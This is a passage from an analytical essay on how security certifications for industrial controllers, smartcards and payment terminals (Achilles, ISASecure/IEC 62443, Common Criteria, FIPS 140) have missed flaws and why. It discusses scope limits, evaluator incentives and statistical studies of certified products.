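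The first is that no test can try everything. A TCP packet begins with a header containing several 16-bit fields, each with 65,536 possible values. Two such fields have about 4.3 billion combinations, and 30 million tests would cover 0.7% of them. Most combinations behave alike, so a tester doesn't need to try them all, but has to guess which ones matter. Some flaws also depend on the order of messages. Wetzels and Hassanien found that WAGO controllers crash if they receive certain requests after the user has logged out, a flaw that a tester would miss by sending the same requests at any other time.

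The platform could also miss a flaw that it had triggered. It treated the controller as a black box and watched only the outputs, the link and the network responses. If a malformed packet overwrote some memory that the controller didn't need in the next few minutes, the outputs would stay on schedule and the controller would pass. An attacker who understood the software might use the same flaw to take over the controller.

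Wetzels and Hassanien do not report which version of each product had the certificate and which had the flaw. For example, Urgent/11 affected Emerson's PACSystems RX3i controllers with firmware version 9.75 or earlier, and Emerson fixed it in version 9.90. The Achilles certificate covers version 10.30. Somebody who matched the names alone would count this as a certified product with a flaw that the test missed, even though the certified version came after the fix. The Siemens power meter might be a similar case. It is not on Siemens's list of July 2018, so it may have got its certificate later, possibly after a fix.

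This explanation probably doesn't cover all six products. Flaws in a TCP/IP stack tend to persist from version to version, because manufacturers seldom rewrite software that seems to work. Emerson's bulletin lists every earlier version of the affected firmware as vulnerable. So a certificate issued before researchers found such a flaw would usually cover a version that had it.

Someone with the Level 2 test suite could settle the matter fairly easily by running it on the last version of each product before the fix. If the products failed, the original testers made a mistake or tested a different version or configuration. If they passed, the suite missed the flaws. Neither GE nor Forescout appears to have published such a test.

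A gap in the test suite would affect more certificates than the six bad ones, because so many devices share the same stack. If the tests miss a flaw in VxWorks once, they will probably miss it in every controller that uses VxWorks in the same way. Testing twenty such controllers is in effect one investigation, though a buyer who sees twenty certificates might think that twenty investigations had found nothing.

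Wetzels and Hassanien started from products with known flaws and looked for certificates. That method can't show how often the test missed flaws, or how many it caught before a product went on sale. Wurldtech's policy of keeping products' failures private makes this harder to judge, and those failures might have been the best evidence for the scheme.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a flaw is outside the test's scope, running the same tests more carefully will not find it, so the certifier has to widen the test or narrow the claim. A test that misses a flaw inside its scope makes an appropriate claim false, and the certifier then needs better tests and a way to recheck old certificates when researchers find a new flaw. The evidence for the first kind of failure is much stronger, because Wurldtech's and Siemens's own documents establish it.

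### The case for the scheme

Achilles addressed a serious problem. A controller that crashes when someone scans the network is dangerous even if nobody attacks it, and a password is little help against a malformed packet that crashes the software before any login. Peterson, who as a Wurldtech partner had a reason to praise the test, called a reliable protocol stack the foundation of a controller's security. But he also said that it was only one part, and that owners would still need authentication, a secure perimeter and much else.

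Within its scope, the certificate also met Anderson and Fuloria's condition that certification cost the maker of a bad product more than the maker of a good one. A manufacturer with a robust controller could submit it as it was, while one whose controller froze had to repair it first and could not substitute good paperwork for the repair.

The other great advantage was that the tests were repeatable. Two laboratories running the same tests on the same version with the same settings should get the same result, while two experts trying to break in might not. GE Digital advertised that manufacturers could use the platform to reproduce a fault and isolate it before releasing a product. Automation also made it practical to retest when the software changed. Siemens, for example, had one model of its S7-1500 controller certified in five successive firmware versions between May 2013 and April 2015.

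A narrow test like this can be useful as part of a broader certificate. The organisation behind ISASecure took that approach, and in 2011 it recognised Wurldtech's tool for its scheme's robustness test (*Wurldtech’s Achilles Satellite™ Gains Formal Recognition for Use in ISASecure EDSA*, 2011). ISASecure assessors also had to examine the device's security functions, such as its login.

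## IEC 62443 and the ISASecure certificates

IEC 62443 covers much of what Achilles left out, including logins, permissions and the way manufacturers develop their software. The International Society of Automation (ISA) drafted the original version, ISA-99, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) now publishes the same texts. Three parts matter most for judging products:

- Part 4-1 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products. It asks for a threat model (a written account of who might attack the product and how), security tests and a procedure for dealing with reported flaws.
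- Part 4-2 covers what a single component, such as a PLC, must be able to do.
- Part 3-3 covers what a complete control system must be able to do.

Part 4-2 of the standard, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), groups its requirements under seven headings: identifying users, controlling what they may do, protecting integrity, protecting confidentiality, restricting the flow of data, responding to events, and keeping the equipment available. Achilles dealt almost entirely with availability. *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components* (2022), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that most requirements apply to every component and a few apply only to one type, such as network switches. Many also have "enhancements", which a product needs only if its manufacturer wants a higher security level.

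ISASecure, a programme of the ISA Security Compliance Institute, issues certificates through private laboratories. The IEC does not certify anything itself. The institute is an industry consortium. Its members in 2013 were two oil companies that buy control equipment (Chevron and ExxonMobil) and four companies that make it (Honeywell, Invensys, Siemens and Yokogawa).

### What the assessor does

According to ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification*, a component must pass four checks. The manufacturer's development process must meet part 4-1. The assessor then examines the documents that process produced for the product, such as its threat model and internal test results. Next, the assessor does a functional assessment of the security features that part 4-2 requires. Finally, the assessor scans the product for known vulnerabilities.

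The scan compares the product with the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps* (Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues, 2023). The researchers work for ABB, which has several of its own controllers on ISASecure's list. The scan therefore misses design flaws without a CVE, which are not in that database. Some manufacturers refuse to assign CVEs to design flaws, as Yokogawa did for its unsigned firmware.

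So the functional assessment has to catch most missing or broken protections. ISASecure specifies what the assessor must do for each requirement, which may or may not include an independent test, according to Göttel and colleagues. Without one, the assessor presumably relies on the manufacturer's documents.

ISASecure's earlier certificate for embedded devices also included a robustness test like Achilles. The consortium dropped the test in August 2019, when it extended the certificate to other types of component. Part 4-1 still requires manufacturers to test their products with malformed input, but the assessor now reads about those tests afterwards.

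### Security levels

The standard defines four security levels by the attacker that a product should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses the system casually or by accident | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attacker | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacker | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
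| 4 | Deliberate attacker | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Wetzels and colleagues complain that the standard doesn't define "moderate resources". They imagine a teenager who enters hacking competitions, has a few weeks free, downloads free tools and knows about Modbus from Wikipedia. She could work out and attack most manufacturers' private extensions of Modbus, but they can't tell whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker. According to the table, this depends only on her resources and motivation. Because her tools are free, one could argue for level 2 on resources. Her motivation is even harder to grade, since the assessor has to do it before any attack happens.

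The standard could state an attacker's resources in working hours, which would at least give assessors a specific figure to debate. But the vagueness may matter less to assessors than to buyers, because part 4-2 turns each level into a list of features, and assessors work from that list. A buyer who sees "level 3" has to guess what kind of attacker those features would stop.

For human logins, for example, level 1 requires the component to identify and authenticate the people who use it. At level 2, it must also tell individual users apart, so a shared password is no longer enough. At level 3, it must support a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Level 4 adds nothing. None of the enhancements requires a tester to try harder to get around the login.

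ISASecure's scheme works the same way. The functional assessment has more requirements at higher levels, but the document check and vulnerability scan stay the same, except that the assessor tolerates less known risk. A "level 4" certificate would therefore mean that the product had more security features than a level 1 product, not that anyone with a state's resources had tried to break into it.

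A simple login that an assessor accepted as protection against accidental misuse also counts towards protection against attacks by a state. Wetzels and colleagues worry that when a manufacturer applies for a higher level, the assessor will probably look only at the added requirements. They give no case of this happening, and a careful assessor might well recheck the login, but ISASecure's description of the levels does not call for a stricter second check.

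### A login that only the client program checks

Engineers and operators usually work through a client, a program on their own computer that sends requests to a server or controller. To test the login, an assessor types the correct password into the client, then a wrong one. The client accepts the first and refuses the second, so the assessor records that the product has authentication.

The test cannot distinguish between two designs. In one, the server checks the password and refuses requests from anyone who has not logged in. In the other, only the client checks the password, and the server carries out any properly formed request, whoever sends it. The second design stops people who use the client as the manufacturer intended, which an attacker has no reason to do. Adding a second authentication factor to the client would satisfy a higher level in the same test, even though the server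 would still not check who sent a request.

Siemens's WinCC OA, which operators use to monitor and control plants, had this weakness. The company's advisory *SSA-111512* (2022) disclosed that the software relied on the client alone to authenticate users unless the customer had turned on server-side authentication or Kerberos, a separate login system. Without either, an attacker could impersonate other users or use the client-server connection without logging in. Siemens rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

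Customers did not need to wait for a patch, because server-side authentication had been available since version 3.15, though it was not the default until version 3.17. Wetzels and Hassanien say that some customers keep the client-side check because it works better with single sign-on, which lets a user log in once for several systems. CISA's *Siemens WinCC OA* listed every release of versions 3.16 to 3.18 as affected, without mentioning the defaults, and reported no known public attacks. NIST's *CVE-2022-33139*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, now also lists three Siemens building management products.

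WinCC OA is an example of a design that would pass a functional test. None of these documents says that it held a security certificate, so it is not evidence that an assessor approved such a design.

It also shows why a certificate needs to specify the configuration. An assessor who tested version 3.17 as delivered would have found a proper server-side check. A customer who then switched to the client-side check for single sign-on would be running the same version without that protection.

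To tell the two designs apart, the assessor can read the source code or design documents, or check whether the server refuses a request from someone who has not logged in. The assessor also has to examine what happens after the login, because a password check on the server is not enough on its own. Wetzels and Hassanien trace the history of the protocol that engineers use to program Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers. At first it had no authentication, and then several versions of a client-side check. Schneider finally moved the check to the controller but did not properly tie later commands to the login, so an attacker could still send commands without the password.

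### Why assessors leave proprietary protocols out

To test whether a server refuses unauthenticated requests, an assessor has to know the format of a request. For an open protocol such as Modbus, the assessor can look it up. For a proprietary protocol, the assessor needs the manufacturer's specification or source code, or has to do the kind of reverse engineering that took Forescout up to six person-months.

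Wetzels and colleagues think this makes assessors more likely to leave proprietary parts out of the target of evaluation. They report that it is not unusual for the target to omit the functions engineers use to program a device, although an attacker who reaches those functions may be able to replace the whole control program.

Automated tools don't solve the problem. Göttel and colleagues compared 15 of them with the requirements of part 4-2. The commercial tools used in certification mostly test a product from the outside, without information about how it works, and very few tools use full information about the product. They found no suitable tool for 11 of the requirements. For example, a person has to check that the owner can switch off functions the plant does not need.

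Some fuzzing tools can learn a proprietary protocol by observing traffic, but they mainly look for crashes and other abnormal behaviour. A controller that carries out a valid command from an unknown sender is working normally, so the fuzzer does not flag it.

Manufacturers already have to show the assessor their threat models and test results, so requiring a protocol specification seems a modest addition. They may worry about trade secrets, but the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Component Security Assurance* (2019) requires the laboratory to keep evaluation information private unless the manufacturer agrees to release it or the institute needs it to manage the programme.

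That privacy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough assessors are. CIP, an open-source project that develops Linux software for industrial equipment, is a rare case in which part of an assessment is public. Its certification body objected to a network port that the software left open, and the developers replied that their software was only a base platform for others to build on. So at least one assessor was looking for ways an attacker could get in, as well as checking for required features.

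### Peterson's criticism of level 1

ISASecure issued its first component certificates in 2011, years before part 4-2 was ready, so the consortium had to write its own criteria. Dale Peterson reviewed them in 2013 and found that level 1 had no requirement for data integrity, which means protection against altered or forged messages. A PLC could become "ISASecure" without checking who had sent a critical command or whether anyone had changed it on the way. Level 1 also required none of the nine security features in the criteria that had the word "basic" in their titles.

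Peterson thought the requirements for the development process were strict, even at level 1, and found it hard to see how a manufacturer could follow them and end up with such a weak product. His explanation was that the manufacturer could assume a secure network that no attacker could reach, in which case the product would need few protections.

One reply is that the levels exist for this reason, and a buyer who wants more protection should ask for a higher one. Peterson expected this reply and agreed that level 2 added a lot. Eric Byres answered a similar criticism from Peterson in an update to Tofino Security's June 2011 article, *Honeywell Leads ICS and SCADA World with ISASecure Certifications*. He said that even at level 1, assessors looked at password management and threat models as well as running an Achilles-type test. He compared passing Achilles to getting into medical school and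 ISASecure certification to qualifying as a doctor, but agreed that neither guaranteed a good doctor.

Byres was right that level 1 covered much more than Achilles. But Peterson objected that buyers would assume any product with the ISASecure name had the basics covered, just as patients assume a qualified doctor has learned them. The levels help an engineer who reads the requirements, but a manager who reads only the press release will get little from them.

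Another reply is that security depends on how the owner installs the equipment. A controller in a locked cabinet with no outside connection may not need a login. Part 4-2 lets a manufacturer meet a requirement through something outside the component, as long as it documents what the owner has to provide. For example, the manufacturer might state in the manual that the controller must sit behind a firewall that checks each user. The ISA Security Compliance Institute defines a component's level as one it can meet "when properly configured and integrated". Under the same definition, the component meets the level without additional countermeasures, which is hard to reconcile with relying on a firewall.

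This is reasonable engineering, but it means that two controllers can have the same level even if one has its own login and the other relies on the owner's firewall. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a method for evaluating products against part 4-2, tells evaluators to check for a statement of whether the component meets each requirement itself or leaves it to the surrounding system. Buyers need this information, so the statement would be more useful to them than the level.

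Certificates for whole systems, under part 3-3, avoid some of this trouble because the assessor examines the components together. ABB's *System 800xA is ISASecure®* describes a level 1 certificate that covers controllers, operators' screens, engineering software, and network switches and firewalls. But it applies to the system ABB sells, not to any particular plant. ISASecure began to fill that gap in February 2026 with its *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*, which evaluates an installed system and the owner's procedures for running it.

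In October 2018, ISASecure replaced its own list of features with the one in part 4-2, which settled half of Peterson's complaint. Part 4-2 requires components to protect the integrity of messages at level 1, but doesn't require them to verify who sent a message until level 2.

### Which criteria the certified products met

The 2018 change also bears on the charge that ICEFALL products certified under IEC 62443 had flaws the standard should have caught. ISASecure's public list of certified components shows which version of the criteria each product met. Three of the Honeywell families in the study, Safety Manager, Experion LX and ControlEdge, are listed with certificates from before the study came out. All of those certificates used criteria from before October 2018.

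The assessors may therefore have applied ISASecure's criteria correctly and passed the products because the criteria were weak. That would be a failure of the scheme but not of part 4-2. This explanation is less convincing for ControlEdge, which had level 2 certificates. Some of the flaws may also have been in versions that no assessor examined.

In September 2026, 37 of the 97 entries on the list still rested on criteria from before the switch to part 4-2. One of these, for a Honeywell safety controller, is dated January 2024, probably because ISASecure lets manufacturers extend a certificate to later versions of the same product.

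### Certificates for the development process

A certificate under part 4-1 describes how an organisation works. It has no level and does not cover any particular product. Wetzels and colleagues left these certificates out of their count because other certificates already imply them. Byres considered the process requirements the most important part of ISASecure, because a manufacturer that learns to design securely can improve all its products, including those it never submits for certification.

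Certified manufacturers have released incomplete patches despite part 4-1, which is evidence against this hope. Wetzels and Hassanien add that such manufacturers have also built other companies' incomplete patches into their own products.

However, incomplete patches are common throughout the software industry. Wetzels and Hassanien cite Google's Project Zero, which studies flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In 2020, a quarter of the flaws it counted were closely related to ones already disclosed, and in 2022 half were. Certified manufacturers could be better than average and still supply many bad examples. To find out whether the certificate helps, someone would have to compare how often certified and uncertified manufacturers release incomplete patches.

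At least two certified manufacturers had flawed products that predated their certificates. A buyer who sees the certificate on the company's website may assume it covers everything in the catalogue.

An ISASecure product certificate guards against this to some extent, because the assessor also requires documents for the product itself. But when a product is older than the process, the manufacturer may write those documents only when it adopts the process. Engineers who write a threat model before they design a protocol may realise that it needs authentication. If they write it ten years afterwards, changing the protocol would break their customers' equipment, so it is much easier to write that the owner should install a firewall. The assessor receives a threat model in both cases. IEC's 2025 evaluation method does not cover components that manufacturers did not develop under part 4-1.

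### Products "based on" the standard

Wetzels and colleagues found uncertified products advertised as "based on" IEC 62443, and manufacturers claimed level 3 or 4 for some of them. Such a claim can be an honest self-declaration. IEC's evaluation method lists manufacturers among its possible users. A manufacturer that follows the requirements carefully may build a better product than a competitor with a level 1 certificate, but the buyer has only the manufacturer's word that it followed them.

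Buyers could quite easily have looked into the boldest of these claims. INCIBE reported in May 2022 that ISASecure had never certified a component above level 2, so no ISASecure component certificate could have supported a claim of level 3 or 4. Other organisations also certify products to IEC 62443, so buyers would still have had to ask the manufacturer who had assessed the product.

The paper doesn't clearly separate these products from the certified ones. It describes the uncertified claims and then concludes, "in other words", that certified products had flaws which the standard should have caught. The uncertified claims are a reason to distrust the marketing, but they don't support that conclusion, because only products that assessors examined can show whether the assessments were any good.

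### Higher levels and newer rules

ISASecure's list has 97 entries, counting successive versions of a product separately. Of these, 66 are at level 1, 26 at level 2, five at level 3 and none at level 4. The earliest level 3 certificate dates from December 2023 and belongs to a power controller from GE Power Conversion.

Another of the five certificates belongs to a Saia-Burgess controller, certified in January 2024. The ICEFALL study found that some older controllers of this brand identified a logged-in user by a network address that an attacker could imitate. The older controllers were also the products that Wetzels and colleagues most often found exposed to the internet, with 2,924 records. The new model may be far better, and its level 3 certificate is some reason to think so. But nobody appears to have published an independent attack on any of the five products, so the certificates are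 the main public evidence for their security.

A buyer can find a recent certificate for a product without learning of its known flaws. ISASecure's list includes an Emerson Ovation controller certified at level 1 in September 2023. Forescout had announced flaws in Ovation in June 2022, but CISA's advisory came out only in 2024. The certified version may not have had those flaws, but a buyer who looked up Ovation in late 2023 could have found a certificate and no CISA advisory on them.

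The rules for assessors have improved more recently. IEC published part 4-2 in 2019 but had no common method for evaluating products against it until January 2025, so two assessors could interpret the same requirement differently. The IEC method gives criteria for each requirement and separates points an evaluator can "check" by simple comparison from those they must "examine" using expertise. It also covers the manufacturer's own security tests and how independent they were. It does not prescribe tools for trying to break in. Because it is not a certification scheme, its effect depends on whether certifiers adopt it.

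A draft European amendment to IEC's part 4-2, circulated in March 2026, would add a binding evaluation method to the standard and link its requirements to the EU's new mandatory rules for digital products. An annex introduces "security test grades". Grading the tests as well as the features could answer the complaint that higher levels bring more requirements but no closer scrutiny. However, the annex is only informative, so assessors would not have to follow it. The consultation closed in June 2026, with publication planned for August 2027.

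## Common Criteria, payment terminals and the incentives of evaluators

The Common Criteria, which governments drew up in the 1990s to certify ordinary IT products such as firewalls and smartcards, have five grades for how hard an evaluator looks for weaknesses and how capable an attacker the product should resist. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,394 certified products as of November 2023. That record is long enough to check whether certificates failed on control equipment for reasons peculiar to it. Mostly the reasons were not peculiar to it, since the same failures had already appeared in IT.

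### Who pays the evaluator

The US government's first certification scheme, nicknamed the Orange Book, ran from 1985 to 2000. Engineers at the National Security Agency examined computers that the government wanted to use for classified information. They had little reason to be lenient, because their own government was the customer. But an evaluation often took two or three years, by which time the product was out of date.

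European governments wanted a scheme that would help their defence companies compete with American ones, and they let manufacturers arrange their own evaluations. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) calls this a "pernicious innovation" because manufacturers began to shop around for the most lenient laboratory. The Common Criteria kept this arrangement for all but the highest evaluation levels.

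An evaluation starts with the security target, a document in which the manufacturer defines what will be evaluated (the target of evaluation) and lists what the product is supposed to do. The manufacturer often bases it on a protection profile for that type of product. A commercial laboratory examines the product and reports to a national authority, typically part of an intelligence agency, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The authority also licenses the laboratories. It publishes the security target and a summary of the results, but the laboratory's full report stays private. According to Patel (2026) in *SoK*, the whole process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

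The overall grade is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. It also covers documents, design and testing, so the attack grade is only one part of it. The United States has dropped EALs and instead requires every product of a given type to meet the same protection profile exactly.

Patel, who evaluated network products at an accredited American laboratory, explains that the penetration testing involves little attacking. The evaluator searches for known flaws, much as in ISASecure's vulnerability scan, and tries whatever the search suggests, acting as an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A buyer who reads that a product has undergone penetration testing may imagine a more thorough effort, with skilled people spending weeks on it.

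FIPS 140 is a narrower American scheme for equipment that handles cryptographic keys. NIST launched it in 1994 with four security levels. Here too, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and the government issues the certificate.

### Payment terminals

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) showed that a criminal could easily tamper with two of the most common payment terminals in Britain and record customers' card details and PINs. Under the protection profile for these terminals, tampering with a single one should cost an attacker at least $25,000. Tampering with the Ingenico i3300 took little more than a paperclip, because card details and PINs travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) adds that criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

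APACS, a trade body for British banks, had sponsored the evaluations and described the terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated them, but nobody had sent the report to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that would have had to review it before issuing a certificate. Electronic Payments International reported that GCHQ had not heard of the work. Visa and APACS refused to disclose the report. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had written it, and this secrecy protected it from its regulator and from embarrassment. APACS was careful to write "evaluated" rather than "certified", but some manufacturers claimed certification, and GCHQ showed no interest in stopping them.

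So, strictly speaking, no certificate failed here. The closest parallel in control equipment is the products that manufacturers advertised as "based on" IEC 62443. But a licensed laboratory did examine the terminals against a profile that set a specific figure, and the terminals missed it by a very wide margin. Because the report is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory overlooked the weakness or described it and the banks accepted the terminals anyway.

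Cardholders had the most reason to read the report. When a customer disputed a payment, the bank might reply that somebody had used the right PIN, so the customer must have been careless or dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues say that banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence for this view, often without disclosing the reports. The customer had not chosen the terminal and could not examine it.

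### How incentives spoil a certificate

Anderson and Fuloria explain such failures by who gains and who loses from a weak evaluation.

Manufacturers often influence the criteria. Lock makers, in effect, wrote the lock standards that ignored bumping, and they chose threats they could deal with fairly easily. Manufacturers can also make criteria too strict. Anderson describes smartcard makers pressing for a rule that would force the makers of rival security devices to isolate their whole development environment from outside networks. The rule would be expensive for the rivals and would not stop a capable spy. The gaps that Peterson found in ISASecure's level 1 are consistent with manufacturer influence, since equipment makers outnumbered buyers in the consortium, but they don't show that the manufacturers asked for them.

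Strict criteria can also address the wrong threat. European law gave legal force to electronic signatures from approved smartcards, and the protection profiles concentrated on the card. But a smartcard has no screen, so a virus on the owner's computer can display one document and send the card a different one to sign. A laboratory could follow the profile perfectly and still approve a card that signs whatever the virus sends it. Achilles had the same flaw, because it tested thoroughly for crashes but not at all for forged commands.

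The IBM 4758's certificate had a narrow scope, covering the hardware but not the banking software. The device had several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, and it had sensors for temperature and X-rays. But the banks cared about the software, which was supposed to stop any one employee from obtaining the most sensitive keys. For compatibility with old equipment, it still supported a weaker kind of key, and Mike Bond found a way to use weak keys to obtain strong ones. In 2001, the computation took two days. The hardware may well have met the certified standard. The old key format was a weakness much like the old protocols that manufacturers keep in their controllers.

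A manufacturer can also narrow the scope of an evaluation through its assumptions. Patel explains that a security target may leave authentication to another system, such as a company's central user directory, and the evaluator then assumes that system works. Each such assumption may be reasonable, but a product with enough of them has hardly been evaluated. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose certification report assumed that no attacker could connect to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. Peterson suspected that controllers had passed ISASecure's level 1 on the same assumption.

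Competition among laboratories lowers standards, because a manufacturer has no reason to pick a strict one. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. Countries compete as well. Anderson considers German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Spanish and Hungarian ones easy, and says that an evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. He gives no data on how often each country's laboratories miss flaws, so his comparison is a well-informed insider's opinion.

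The authorities are supposed to prevent this by withdrawing licences. In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, however many flaws had later turned up in the products it passed. Murdoch and colleagues knew of none in 2012, and Anderson wrote in 2020 that it had never happened.

A dispute from the late 1990s suggests why. The British and German governments thought a French proposal for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive, was insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and hired an English laboratory to evaluate it. The British government could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, so it gave way. An authority that withdraws a laboratory's licence faces the same problem on a larger scale, because every certificate based on that laboratory's work becomes suspect.

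Two more mechanisms, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance. Adverse selection affects who seeks a certificate. The TRUSTe seal, for example, attracted the dishonest websites that had most to gain from it. Moral hazard arises when having a certificate makes people less careful. British banks could point to the security of the new chip-and-PIN system and leave customers or shops with the losses from fraud, so they had less reason to prevent it. Card fraud in Britain rose by half in the three years after the system arrived. Anderson and Fuloria blame the shift in liability, but fraud can also rise for other reasons, such as the growth of online shopping.

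### The prediction of 2009

Some people in the control industry wanted to adopt the Common Criteria, and NIST had already sponsored protection profiles for control equipment. Anderson and Fuloria, writing for that industry, advised against adoption. The process was slow and expensive, was poorly suited to products that need regular patches, and largely left out whether people could use a product safely, which matters a great deal in a control room.

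Anderson and Fuloria expected private schemes such as Achilles to do better because plant owners, unlike cardholders, are powerful and well informed, and so would not want a scheme that offered only the appearance of security. They noted that Shell had agreed to push for Wurldtech's certification in its purchasing requirements. They also thought that regulating the certifiers would very likely be a mistake. ABB, whose controllers held certificates from two private schemes, was paying for Fuloria's research.

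Plant owners did take part, as predicted. Chevron and ExxonMobil joined the ISASecure consortium, and Achilles subjected controllers to real hostile traffic. The record also shows little sign that laboratories went easy on controllers, though their reports are private, so leniency would be hard to see. ISASecure even looked at how a manufacturer handles reports of flaws after the sale, as Anderson and Fuloria had asked.

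But Forescout's study showed, thirteen years after the prediction, that owners had not gotten controllers with basic protections. Their own interests partly explain this. Owners already knew that their controllers crashed easily, and they could estimate what a crash would cost. Sabotage was much harder to price because so few cases were on record. Achilles gave owners a meaningful certificate of resistance to crashes.

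Anderson and Fuloria had already identified another part of the explanation in *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure*. They imagine a terrorist group that destroys one oil refinery. The owner loses about $1 billion, half in damage and half in lost profit, and will spend enough on security to deal with a loss of that size. If the group destroys six refineries, the country runs short of fuel and the cost to society might reach $100 billion, but the six owners together lose only about $6 billion. Owners therefore bear the losses from an ordinary attack but only a small share of the losses from the kind that most worries governments, so they will demand less security than the public needs.

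The same paper points out that a utility is typically tied to its control-system manufacturer for at least 25 years. An oil company has a lot of bargaining power while it is choosing a system and much less afterwards. It can also put a firewall in front of an insecure controller, which is far cheaper than replacing it. An owner who plans to use a firewall has less reason to insist on a secure controller.

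Anderson and Fuloria were therefore right that owners would want a certificate with substance, but they overestimated how much substance owners would ask for. Strictly speaking, they predicted only that private schemes would do better than the Common Criteria. Testing that prediction would require a comparable set of controllers with Common Criteria certificates, and no one has identified any in Forescout's sample.

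The failure of private schemes does not show that regulation would have worked. The American electricity industry introduced compulsory security standards in the same period, and they covered any power station able to start up without help from the grid. Some plant managers removed that ability so that the standards would not apply. Grid operators need such stations to restore power after a large blackout, so the standards made the system less reliable in at least one respect.

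### Chips that evaluators attack

The best case for certification comes from smartcards and similar security chips. A thief can take a bank card home and work on it, so the chip has to withstand someone with tools and time. Evaluators test many of these chips at the highest attack grade. Anderson, who criticises most of the Common Criteria, says that a committee of European intelligence agencies kept these evaluations "honest for a while". Even Roche, who attacks such chips for a living and found one of the worst flaws in them, describes the evaluations as extremely time-consuming and the laboratories as highly skilled in *EUCLEAK* (2024).

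Even these chips have failed. Infineon, one of the largest makers, supplied a software library that generated cryptographic keys in pairs, one public and one private. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found that the keys had a structure that let someone who knew only the public key calculate the private one, without access to the device. They estimated that this would take at most about $40,000 of rented computing for a common key length. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be a hundred to a thousand times as many. Since at least 2012, the flaw had been in products with FIPS 140 certificates and Common Criteria certificates above EAL5.

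The team found the flaw by exporting large numbers of keys from smartcards and studying their statistics, without taking a chip apart. A laboratory with the same chips could have done this if it had thought to look.

Roche's own discovery, EUCLEAK, affects Infineon's library for a different kind of signature. The chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs depend slightly on its secret key, so an attacker with expensive equipment, considerable skill and a few minutes with the device can work out the key. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still advises people to keep using the affected YubiKeys (small devices for logging in to websites) because they are much safer than a password alone. Infineon confirmed to Roche that it had developed a patch, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, publicly acknowledged the flaw, as SC Media reported.

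The flaw had survived 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had been a separate investigation with a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 1 in 60. So either the chance was well under 5% each time or the evaluations were not really separate, and both are plausible. Roche believes nobody had previously shown this type of attack on the calculation concerned, though researchers had attacked a closely related one.

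Evaluators also rely on one another's work. When a manufacturer puts a certified chip in a card, the card's evaluator can build on the chip's evaluation. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues traced which certified products depend on which others. The product with the most dependants, 77, was an Infineon chip with the faulty key generator. A flaw in VxWorks could spread in the same way through many controllers with Achilles certificates, but Common Criteria encourages the reuse. Germany and the Netherlands require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months, which helps only if the evaluator finds what the previous one missed.

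It was also hard to work out who had the faulty chips. Infineon learned of the first flaw in February 2017. In June an Austrian company sent a warning round the EU, but it named two card products and the company that had assembled them, not the maker of the chip. Estonia's identity cards, which its citizens use to vote online, contained a different certified chip with the same vulnerable library. Estonia found out at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections. Owners of controllers containing ProConOS had much the same difficulty working out whether they were affected.

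Patel points out that when a flaw is found after certification, the owner must either install the patch and run an uncertified version or keep running a certified version with a known flaw. As far as NinjaLab knew, Infineon's patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published. Manufacturers can make minor changes through a shorter procedure, and *sec-certs* looks at 25 such updates to products with known flaws. One manufacturer used the procedure to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several others argued that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation and kept their reasoning confidential.

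Still, these failures differ greatly from those in Forescout's study. Specialists needed new mathematics or laboratory equipment to break the chips, while many of the controllers had fixed passwords or no authentication. Serious attack testing probably explains some of the difference. But criminals have been stealing from bank cards for decades, so chip makers would have had good reason to improve their products even without certificates. The makers of controllers had far fewer attacks to learn from.

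### Whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer flaws

The largest statistical study of the question is *sec-certs*, by Janovsky and colleagues. Their software collected the public documents on 5,356 certificates and matched the products to entries in the US vulnerability database. In a manual check of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates. Of these vulnerabilities, 41% were public before the product was certified, although some manufacturers may have patched them by then.

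The researchers then compared how demanding each evaluation was with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities discovered while the certificate was valid. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that stricter requirements go with fewer or milder flaws.

| What the evaluation graded | Number of flaws | Average severity |
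|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Range of items under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |

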